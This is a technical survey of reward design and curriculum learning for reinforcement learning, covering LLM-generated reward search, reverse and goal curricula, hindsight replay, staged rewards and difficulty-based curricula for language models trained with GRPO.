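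Potential-based shaping alone can make two rewards for the same goal correlate weakly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a test using EPIC, a distance measure that cancels out such shaping. Two rewards with the same best policies have a distance of 0, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, rewards from Eureka and two similar methods were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Ma and colleagues used different tasks, but the result suggests that raw correlation exaggerates the difference. Further rounds of search did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's, and closer rewards did not produce better agents.

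Some of these rewards also work outside simulation. *Text2Touch* (2025) reports that a robot hand with touch sensors learned to rotate an object in the air about all three axes, using a reward written by a language model. The hand beat the best published results from human-engineered rewards.

### Better searches, or more of the same?

Eureka revises only the best reward from the previous round, so it can lose a good design after one unlucky round. Later methods keep more of their history. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) maintains several populations of rewards, and RF-Agent arranges its attempts in a search tree. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards so far and uses the language model for three separate tasks: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs and combining good rewards.

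Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six Isaac Gym tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max for all of them. They normalised each score so that 0 is an agent trained on a sparse reward and 1 is an agent trained on the human reward. One task, opening a cabinet, has a large effect on the averages:

| Reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 |
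| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

REvolve's scores on the six tasks average 1.97, which differs slightly from its published average. On the cabinet task, the human reward scored only 0.12 and R²E scored 1.00, so that task alone contributes a ratio of about 8. The newer methods still lead on the other five tasks, but by much less.

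*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a broader study, covering 21 tasks and six published methods, all rebuilt in one framework called BIRD. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. A typical search trained 40 agents, for a million steps each on most tasks. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also switched on 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped. These were all simple changes, such as summarising the feedback or testing each agent at the point in training where it had earned the most reward.

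Even the value of feedback between rounds is in doubt. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32 without feedback. In the BIRD experiments, a single round of 80 candidates without feedback did about as well as ten rounds of eight, but most of the tasks were easy. With only 16 candidates in total, several rounds did better than one on three of the ten tasks, including inserting a peg and opening a drawer.

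Other methods try to reduce the computation each candidate needs. CARD writes one reward per round and checks it on recorded episodes before training. If the reward doesn't score successful episodes above failed ones, CARD rejects it. In the BIRD comparison, CARD used about a tenth of the simulation steps and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoids training every agent from scratch by starting each new one from a blend of the best policy so far and a random one.

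### Separating a reward's structure from its numbers

A language model may choose the right reward terms but get a constant wrong, and the search may then discard a good idea. *R∗* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) handles the choice of terms and the choice of constants separately. It builds rewards from modules. The language model revises some rewards, and the program creates others by moving a module from one reward to another, without calling the model.

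To set the numbers, the language model writes several small programs called critics. Each critic compares two short stretches of recorded behaviour and picks the better one. R∗ keeps the comparisons on which at least three of five critics agree, and adjusts the reward's parameters to fit them. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that stretch A is better than stretch B depends on the difference between their total rewards:

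P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose a corridor reward gives w for each correct step, and the critics prefer a stretch with five correct steps to one with two. The formula gives that preference a probability of 57% if w is 0.1 and 95% if w is 1, so fitting raises w. The calculation needs only recorded behaviour, whereas AutoRL had to train an agent for every set of weights it tried. R∗ still trains agents to compare finished rewards, which it ranks by how well the agents do on the task objective.

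On eight robotic tasks, agents trained with rewards from R∗ learned faster and had higher final success than agents trained with Eureka's. However, requiring at least three of the five critics to agree is a weak safeguard. If every critic had to pick one of the two stretches, at least three would always agree, so the rule can only remove comparisons in which some critics call a tie. All five critics may also share the same mistake because a single language model wrote them.

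### When a candidate can be judged

Testing a reward by fully training an agent on it takes a lot of compute. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a shorter test. Its method, RHyVE, makes one copy of a partly trained agent for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly on its candidate, then compares the copies on the task objective. The copies start out identical, so luck in earlier training can't favour one reward over another.

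Whether the test works depends on how much the agent can already do. Suppose one reward function for the corridor rewards every correct step, and another rewards correct steps up to position 15 and wrong steps after that. Two copies of the agent, each trained on one of these functions, learn the same behaviour until they reach position 15, so a test that ends before then can't distinguish the good function from the bad one.

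Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect on the cabinet task with three candidates. They called a comparison reliable if the same candidate won at least 75% of repeated tests by a clear margin. The first reliable comparison came at checkpoint 1,000 with tests of 200 or 400 updates, and at checkpoint 1,500 with tests of 50 or 100 updates. Even reliable comparisons could produce different winners depending on test length. At checkpoint 1,500, one candidate won the two shorter tests and another won the 400-update test.

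If the best reward changes as the agent improves, it may help to switch rewards during training. Wu and colleagues tried starting with a dense reward and changing to one closer to the task after 50 epochs. These are averages over eight runs:

| Training | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward throughout, with extra training equal to the cost of testing | 0.339 | 0.019 |
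| Dense reward first, then the later reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |

Runs varied so much that the difference in peak score between the first and last rows could easily be chance (p = 0.305), and extra training accounts for most of that difference. The clearer benefit is that agents trained on both rewards kept more of what they had learned. But the switch came at epoch 50, apparently long before the comparisons became reliable, so the result is better evidence for switching rewards than for the test.

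When a language model wrote the rewards, the same schedule raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of candidates but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. The tests added 1,732 seconds of computation for three candidates and 5,850 seconds for ten, and with ten they identified the best candidate only half the time. On a cube-stacking task, nearly every agent scored zero, so no comparison was possible.

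### When a model judges the behaviour

The searches described so far need a person to define the task objective. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) has the language model define it instead. The model reads a description of the system and the goal, writes its own performance measures and uses them to rank the trained agents. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so the method needed several runs to find a good one.

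A human judge can also replace a formula. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid and describe in words how its running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting runner to Eureka's original, although the new one was slightly slower.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write a reward for them. After training, GPT-5 examines images and reward values from each agent's episodes and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent with the highest average wins the round, and GPT-5 revises the reward to correct the faults it noted.

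In one example, the instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid leaned on the package with its torso instead of using its hands. GPT-5 changed the reward by multiplying the term for forward movement by the weaker of the two hand contacts, so pushing earned nothing unless both hands touched the package. Eureka's agents solved the same task by throwing the package.

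Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test. For alignment, meaning how well the behaviour matched the instruction, they used ratings from GPT-4.1:

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the human reward on the humanoid tasks. Each search on the 12 tabletop tasks trained 20 agents for 50 million steps each, or a billion steps. On the four humanoid tasks, each search trained 40 agents for 10 million steps each. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of RDA's gain over Eureka came from that analysis. But RDA chose its rewards using one OpenAI model's ratings, and a second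 OpenAI model rated the results, whereas Eureka chose its rewards by success rate. Part of the gap in alignment may therefore reflect similarities in how the two models rate.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides an outside check on such ratings. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot cares for a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The two raters mostly agreed with each other (0.83), so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The study measured human errors, but the researchers expect vision-language models to have the same trouble, because video doesn't show quantities such as force. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000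 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

A low correlation can reflect a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the rater. Of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl on the humanoid benchmark, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two controllers by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. A search guided by that benchmark would favour such behaviour, and a judge would be right to mark it down.

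The BIRD researchers also ran two versions of one search method that differed only in how they ranked candidates. The version that used the benchmark's reward came first overall, and the version that used a vision-language model came second, without access to the benchmark score. The final measure was the benchmark score, so this comparison has the opposite bias to that of Lee and colleagues.

Judges can also fail because they lack information. In the BIRD study, a vision-language model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and people noticed this only when they looked at the clips. The researchers recommend giving the judge any measurements the task depends on, such as speed when the task is to run fast.

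## Training on easier versions of the task first

A curriculum usually keeps the reward fixed and changes the situations in which the agent trains, whereas reward search keeps the task fixed and changes the reward. In the corridor, an agent that starts at the entrance takes about a million episodes to get its first reward, while one that starts at position 19 succeeds half the time. Training can therefore begin near the end of the corridor, with the starting position moved back toward the entrance as the agent improves.

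*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a curriculum as a way of ordering an agent's experience so that it learns faster or better. Its example is Quick Chess, a series of small games that teaches children chess. The first game has only pawns on a 5 × 5 board, the next adds the king, and the last is the full game. A designer can fix the order in advance, as in Quick Chess, or a program can choose each task based on what the agent can already do.

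Narvekar and colleagues note that some comparisons involving a curriculum count only the training on the final task and leave out the time spent on easier ones. The corridor figures below count every episode.

### Learning backwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from starts that spread outwards from the goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and success ends the episode. The expected return from any start is therefore the probability of success from there. The method goes as follows:

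1. The designer supplies one state in which the task is complete, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg.
2. Starting from that state, the program takes random walks of 50 actions each and records the states it passes through. It collects 10,000 states and picks 200 of them as new starts.
3. It adds 100 starts from earlier rounds and trains the agent from all 300.
4. It estimates the agent's success rate from each start, using the training episodes themselves, and keeps the starts with a rate between 0.1 and 0.9.
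5. It takes new random walks from the starts it kept, and the cycle repeats.

Below a success rate of 0.1 the agent rarely sees a reward, and above 0.9 it has little left to learn. (MiMo-V2.6's training applies a similar filter when it discards tasks that every attempt passes or every attempt fails.)

The program takes random actions instead of picking random positions because a small change in a robot arm's joint angles can move its hand a long way, perhaps into the middle of the peg. Any state that the program reaches by taking actions in the simulator is physically possible.

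The method makes three assumptions. The program must be able to start an episode with the agent in any state. It must be given at least one goal state. Random actions must be able to lead from the goal to every relevant starting state and back, so the task can't include steps that the agent can't undo.

Florensa and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal from one set of starting states is optimal from any other, provided the two sets cover the same states. A curriculum of starting states therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is also the main advantage of potential-based shaping. Unlike shaping, a curriculum also helps methods that use only each episode's total reward, because more episodes have a nonzero total.

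### The corridor in reverse

The simple Q-learner from the earlier examples, with the original reward of 1 at the end of the corridor, first starts at position 19. It guesses there, so its first success takes two episodes on average. That success raises its estimate for the correct action above 0, and it always takes that action afterwards. It then starts at position 18, where it has only one new choice to make, and again needs about two episodes. All 20 positions take about 40 episodes. A learner that needs several successes before it settles on an action has to practise longer at each stage.

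Moving the start back by more than one step at a time means fewer stages, but a longer wait in each:

| Steps back per stage | Stages | Average wait for a success in each stage | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 (no curriculum) | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

These totals count only the wait for a first success at each stage and assume the agent masters each stage before starting the next. Keeping the success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 would keep the jumps small. An untrained agent three steps from the end succeeds one time in eight, which is within that band, but at four steps its success rate is below 0.1.

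A curriculum that moves on before the agent has mastered each stage can bring back the sparse-reward problem. If the agent gets each practised step right only 90% of the time, then when it starts at position 0, with one new choice and 19 practised ones, its chance of completing the walk is about 7%.

Reverse curriculum generation could not produce this sequence of starts, because the corridor runs only one way and a random walk from the end never reaches position 19. Someone has to list the positions or give the program a model of the corridor so it can work backwards.

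### What the robots learned

Florensa and colleagues tested their method on two mazes and two tasks for a robot arm with seven joints. In the ring task, the arm has to lift a ring over a tight-fitting peg 15 cm tall and slide it to the bottom. In the key task, it has to insert a key at the right angle, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. In the tests, the arm started anywhere within 40 cm of the peg or keyhole.

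Ordinary training, with starts drawn evenly from the whole test region, succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starts very close to the goal. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the ring test's starts, so ordinary training failed even on some of these. Agents trained with the curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant starts, using the same learning algorithm and reward. The random walks added only about 10,000 simulator steps per round, compared with 50,000 for a single training batch.

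The results may overstate how well the trained arm performs from an arbitrary starting position. The researchers built the test set by taking long random walks from the goal, and the curriculum finds its starting positions in much the same way, so positions that random walks seldom reach are rare in both.

Adding a penalty for distance from the goal hardly affected performance on the ring task and made it considerably worse on the key task. Near the goal, the agent could learn from the sparse reward alone. Farther away, distance was a poor guide, because a key can be close to its final position and still be at the wrong angle. Florensa and colleagues describe a similar problem in the ring task, where an agent rewarded for closeness sets the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top.

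### Does the order matter?

The benefit could come from the order of the starts or just from their variety, and the corridor allows an exact comparison. If the simple Q-learner starts each episode at a random position, it learns position 19 first, then 18, and so on, because it can't learn a position until the next one has a value above 0. Each position takes about 20 episodes, except for the few nearest the entrance, which take longer. The total is about 430 episodes, roughly ten times as many as with the curriculum but only about 1/2,400 as many as with a fixed start.

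Florensa and colleagues also removed the filter, so that starts still spread out from the goal but were not selected by success rate. Agents learned more slowly than with the filter but better than with ordinary training. In the simplest maze, it was also feasible to run the ideal version, which tests starts from the whole maze and keeps every one inside the band. This improved learning further but required several orders of magnitude more resources.

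With enough simulation, varied starting states alone may be enough. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OmniReset, which starts a simulated robot in four kinds of state: reaching for an object, near it, holding it, and close to the goal. It uses neither a curriculum nor human demonstrations, yet it scales to a range of long manipulation tasks. Ordinary training on the ring and key tasks also used varied starts and failed, but it spread them evenly over a wide region, so few were close enough to the goal to be useful. OmniReset deliberately includes states from every part of the task.

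### Finding the starts with a model

Random walks from the goal are a poor way to find new starting states when the system is unstable. A quadrotor that fires its rotors at random soon tumbles, and a half-trained agent could not recover from the states it passes through. With a moving car, the states it can reach next differ from the states it could have come from. Acting at random from the goal may therefore never produce useful starting states.

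*BaRC* (Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) replaced the random walks with a calculation. The method uses an approximate model of the robot's physics to compute a backward reachable set, which contains every state from which some sequence of controls brings the robot to a target after a short time T. In the corridor, with T equal to one step, the set for the end is position 19, the set for position 19 is position 18, and so on. The program trains the agent on starts from this set mixed with older starts. When the agent succeeds from a large enough share of them, the program computes the next set back. It uses the approximate model only to choose starts, and the agent learns in the full simulator.

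Ivanovic and colleagues compared three ways of training a car to reach a point at the right speed and heading, to within 0.1 metres, 0.1 metres per second and 0.1 radians. They tested the car from 100 starts behind the goal. With BaRC, it succeeded from more than 95% of them after under 30 rounds of training, in all five runs. With the random-walk curriculum, it succeeded from 20 to 40% and hardly improved after 40 rounds. With ordinary training, it received almost no reward.

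The quadrotor had to fly past obstacles to a corner of a two-dimensional room. It received a reward of 1,000 for arriving, a small penalty for thrust and a large penalty for crashing. Ordinary training taught it to hover in place, which avoided a crash. With an added penalty for distance from the goal, it hovered slightly closer. The random-walk curriculum never produced starting points far enough from the goal for the quadrotor to learn to fly there from the real starting point. With BaRC, it learned to reach the goal every time within four to eight rounds.

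Each round of BaRC took two to three times as long as a round of ordinary training, but BaRC still needed far less total time. In the main car experiment, however, the planning model was the simulator itself. Ivanovic and colleagues report similar results with inaccurate models. Exact reachable sets become impractical to compute beyond about five state variables, so the method breaks larger systems into parts of one or two variables, which makes the result less accurate.

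### Changing the goal instead of the start

A curriculum can also keep the start fixed and move the goal. In the corridor, the agent would begin at position 0 and try to reach position 1, then position 2, and so on. Each new goal adds one unknown choice, so the total is again about 40 episodes, provided the agent applies what it learned for one goal to the next. This version doesn't require anyone to place the agent partway along the corridor.

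*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to propose goals. One of the GAN's two networks generates goals, and the other learns to distinguish good goals from bad ones. A goal is good if the agent reaches it between 10% and 90% of the time. The first goals are places the untrained agent happens to visit. After that, two thirds of the goals in each round come from the generator and one third from earlier rounds.

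In a maze with several paths, the average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 0.014 after one round to 0.53 after ten and 0.98 after 100. In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to reach any point in open space or in a U-shaped maze. Agents trained on goals chosen evenly from the whole space did very badly, because most goals were out of reach. When the researchers gave those agents a penalty for distance from the goal, the robot learned to stand still to avoid a larger penalty.

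A distance penalty sometimes works well. In another of these tests, a point had to move along a narrow strip, where the best route is a straight line to the goal. The distance penalty worked perfectly, while the generated goals did less well as the number of dimensions grew. A curriculum is most useful when nobody knows a good measure of progress.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) adds a second goal to an episode after it is over. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a box to one place and it ends up in another. The episode failed, but the same actions would have succeeded if the second place had been the target. The program stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the place the box reached, and computes the reward for each. Early on, the relabelled goals are places that an unskilled agent reaches by accident. They become harder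 to reach as the agent improves, so the method acts as a curriculum without anyone designing one.

The effect is clearest in a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to turn a random string of n bits into a target string. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until the strings match. A standard Q-learning network, DQN, solved the puzzle only up to n = 13. With relabelling, DQN easily solved it up to n = 50, where there are about a million billion possible strings.

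In the corridor, an agent that fails at position 7 has produced an example of how to reach position 7. The example helps only if what the agent learns from it carries over to other goals. A learner with a separate table of Q-values for each goal would record a success for position 7 but learn nothing about reaching the end. Hindsight replay therefore uses a neural network that takes the goal as an input. If learning carried over perfectly, the agent would fail about 20 times before it completed the walk, the same as with a reward for each correct step.

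Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. DDPG, the learning algorithm AutoRL used for navigation, solved none of these tasks on its own but solved all three almost perfectly with hindsight replay. On the sliding task, results were near-perfect only when the relabelled goals were ones reached later in the same episode, with four or eight such goals for each step.

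The researchers also replaced the sparse reward with several rewards based on the object's distance from the target. No agent trained on these rewards solved any task, with or without relabelling. One reason may be that such rewards penalize an agent for moving the box the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it.

### Filling in web forms

The same ideas apply outside robotics. In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to follow instructions such as booking a flight between two airports on a given date. The form allows about 14 million different instructions. The agent receives a reward of 1 if every field is correct at the end and −1 otherwise, and loses 0.1 for each step.

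The researchers tried two curricula. In one, a program that already knows the correct actions (an oracle) fills in part of the form before the agent takes over. The oracle handles each element with a probability of 0.85 at first, and that probability gradually falls to 0. In the other, the agent starts with an empty form but has to complete only one element, then two, and so on.

Without a curriculum or a denser reward, the agent never completed a booking. It learned to press the submit button immediately, because it lost less reward by failing quickly than by failing slowly. Either curriculum raised its success rate above 90% when combined with an extra input that matched words in the instruction to words on the page. Without that input, the agent still never succeeded, because it could not tell which field was which.

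Shaping did even better than the curricula here. With a reward for each correctly completed field and the same extra input, the agent solved the task completely. (The reward was γ times the change in potential, which differs slightly from the form in the invariance theorem.) Unlike a keyhole, a form makes progress easy to measure, because the program can count the correct fields.

An oracle that can fill in the form correctly has already solved the task, so Gur and colleagues also tried a version without one. A simple program fills in a form at random, and a second network infers which instruction the result would satisfy. Like hindsight replay, this turns random behaviour into examples of success. The second network got the whole instruction right 96% of the time. The agent trained on these examples, and on a denser reward computed from them, reached a success rate of 99%.

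### Introducing the reward in stages

Some curricula do change the reward. Robot designers often add penalties for wasted energy or jerky movement to the task reward, and these penalties apply before the agent has learned anything useful. Suppose each step in the corridor reduces the reward by 0.01. A complete walk still earns 0.80, but an agent that has never finished has only seen that longer walks lower its reward, so it learns to end the episode immediately. The web agent that pressed submit and the quadrotor that hovered had learned much the same thing.

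Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, first train the agent only on the reward terms for the task, then add the penalties. The program records both rewards for every step, so it can reuse old experience after the switch. In simulated control tasks with a penalty for large actions, the curriculum made little difference when the penalty was small and helped more as the penalty grew. It had no effect when the agent couldn't learn the task even without penalties. Delaying the penalties removes one reason the agent might stop attempting the task early in training, but it doesn't make a sparse task reward more frequent.

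That method switched stages when a measure of the policy's fit passed a fixed threshold, which needed tuning and which some runs never reached. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, switch when the task reward stops improving, then phase in the other terms gradually. The full reward is

r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour,

where w rises from 0 to its final value, over 200,000 steps in the main experiments. The averages cover two learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, with three runs of each:

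| Test | Full reward throughout | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks, success rate (w = 0.25) | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, success rate (average over three values of w) | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Twelve control tasks, task reward (w = 0.5) | 0.419 | 0.594 |

The advantage has an upper limit. On the robot-arm tasks, nearly every agent failed at w = 0.75, with or without the curriculum.

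On the mobile robot, agents trained using TD3 with the curriculum succeeded at least as often as those trained without it, but received a slightly lower total reward. The agents trained without the curriculum took smaller actions and had slightly longer episodes, which led to a higher reward. A curriculum can thus produce a policy that people would prefer but that scores lower on the written reward, which suggests that the weights in the reward were wrong.

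The two studies disagree about why staging works. In the 2024 study, erasing the network's weights at the switch made the results much worse, so Freitag and colleagues concluded that staging works because of the skill learned in the first stage. In the 2026 study, agents with erased weights soon recovered and finished about as well as those that kept them. The gradual transition may explain the difference, since an agent that starts again at the switch still trains for a while on something close to the simple reward. The newer test also had only two runs on each of two tasks. Evidence from other groups is also mixed. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2025 study of autonomous trucks in which a three-stage reward curriculum was largely ineffective.

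### Where curricula break down

Nearly all of these results come from simulators, where a program can put a robot in any position instantly. On a physical robot, someone would have to put the ring back on the peg before each early episode, and no one can set a quadrotor in mid-air at a chosen speed and angle. Even in simulation, the starting states have to be physically possible. *Gen2Dex* (2026) takes its starting states from generated videos of hands manipulating objects. In most of the raw poses, the hand and the object overlapped, and a backward curriculum that used these poses solved none of ten tasks.

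Hindsight replay avoids this problem because it only relabels what happened. Andrychowicz and colleagues did start half the training episodes for the lifting task with the box already in the gripper, but they later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. They still trained in simulation and then moved the finished policy to a real arm. It succeeded in only two of five attempts at first, because it had learned from exact box positions and the camera's estimates were slightly off. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five.

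An agent that trains only on distant starts may also forget how to complete the last few steps, and then it fails from every start. Reverse curriculum generation, BaRC and the goal generator all mix in old starts or goals to prevent this. Staged rewards have no equivalent safeguard against forgetting the task itself, and in some of the 2024 experiments an agent that had succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second.

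Replaying old starts does not help if the collection is lopsided. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a robot arm to grasp an object and mapped the positions from which it succeeded. Two runs of the same method produced very different maps. In one, the arm succeeded from distant positions on one side but failed from many easier ones. The method picks new starts near those it has kept, so an early bias towards one side tends to grow. Chiu and colleagues reduced the problem by training several agents at once and periodically swapping their critics, the networks that estimate how good each state is.

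A curriculum cannot correct a wrong goal. The quadrotor's goal was to enter a region of the room, and the test did not require it to stop there. Ivanovic and colleagues found that it learned to fly at the region extremely aggressively. An adaptive curriculum can build on such a mistake, because it uses the goal test to decide what the agent has mastered. If the ring task accepted any ring within 10 cm of the bottom of the peg, an arm could pass by setting the ring down beside the peg. The program would count the starting positions where this worked as mastered and move on to more distant ones, and the arm would learn to set the ring beside the peg from all over the table.

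## Curricula for language models trained on checkable answers

A language model that learns mathematics or programming from verifiable rewards can score 0 on every attempt, like the agent in the corridor. To get around this, researchers have developed several curricula similar to those used for robots.

### When every answer gets the same score

Many of these models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives answer i a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group as a whole:

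Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer out of 8 is right, the mean reward is 0.125, the right answer has an advantage of about 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.38. If all 8 answers are wrong or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean, so the problem adds nothing to the update.

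Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. A group of 8 then contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives the average number of answers a model must write to get at least one correct and one incorrect answer, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that an answer is correct.

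| Success rate p | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Answers needed for one of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 |

A problem also stops being useful once the model has nearly mastered it, because a success rate of 0.99 gives the same figures as 0.01. In the corridor, about one in 131,000 groups of 8 episodes starting from the entrance includes a success. When the episodes start from position 17, three steps from the end, 66% of groups contain both successes and failures.

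### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, has the model write a group of 16 answers to each problem. Like the training of MiMo-V2.6, it discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Its "dynamic sampling" draws more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups, and only then updates the model.

The DAPO team trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model scored 30% when trained with plain GRPO. Four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. With dynamic sampling, the model also reached a given score sooner, even though the method discards some of the generated answers.

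Other tests of the filter have been less favourable. With groups of 8, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling increased the computation required and held back improvement after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a problem and leave the wrong ones, but this doesn't fit DAPO, which keeps or discards whole groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a more convincing objection. On a hard problem, nearly every right answer is already in a mixed group, so filtering hardly changes the average weight of right answers. Most wrong answers are in uniform groups, which the filter removes, so the average weight of the remaining wrong answers grows. Training then does more to discourage the wrong answers the model happened to write than to reinforce the rare right one.

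A program can also choose problems before the model answers them. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, had a separate model attempt each problem 128 times and used the percentage of failures as its difficulty. Their method, AdaRFT, keeps a target difficulty T, which starts at 0. At each step the model trains on the 1,024 problems closest to the target, and the program then adjusts the target using the average reward R:

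T' = T + 50 · tanh(2(R − 0.5))

If the model gets 70% of the answers right, the target difficulty rises by 19 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If it gets 50% right, the target difficulty stays the same. Shi and colleagues aimed for a 50% success rate because rewards of 0 and 1 vary most at that rate. Aiming for 20% or 80% gave worse results.

Trained on problems spread evenly across difficulty levels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with one curriculum, against 37.2% with ordinary training. When most of the training problems were easy, the gain was only 0.7 points. Filtering the problems once at the start, or raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule, did little better than ordinary training.

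Each of these results comes from a single run, and the reported savings in training time leave out the computation needed to measure difficulty. Scoring 10,000 problems took 1.28 million attempts, while 100 training steps at one answer per problem take about 100,000. Difficulty ratings from GPT-4o required much less computation but produced a smaller gain.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) found that models performed better on hard problems when the curriculum began with problems of medium difficulty rather than the easiest ones. Beginning with the hardest problems made learning slower and less consistent.

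### When the model never succeeds

Selecting among existing problems does not produce correct answers to the ones the model fails to solve. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the 17,000 problems in DAPO's collection, with 32 attempts at each. Dynamic sampling would discard most of the rest.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation with a puzzle. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it, and GRPO-style training made no difference.

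Three methods designed for sparse rewards failed as well. Two of them score each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of success, which they estimate from further attempts. When all those attempts fail, every step scores zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh had a stronger model make the attempts for one of these methods, at least half of the steps got nonzero scores, but the trained model often ended up repeating characters or words.

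Adding an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem without changing the algorithm. The resulting model solved about 85% of the large graphs, and even a model trained only on the small ones solved about 65%. Other easy graphs did not help. On graphs with two long branches, the model learned to explore only two branches, and on graphs with five very short ones, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest including every available difficulty, since a mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked.

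In one mathematics experiment, adding easier problems to the training set reduced a model's success on hard ones. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. After training on these alone, the model solved 32.9% of them within 16 attempts. When the researchers added 256 easier problems to the training set, it solved only 23.8% of the hard ones. They attribute this to ray interference, in which updates favour problems that already yield reward at the expense of those that don't.

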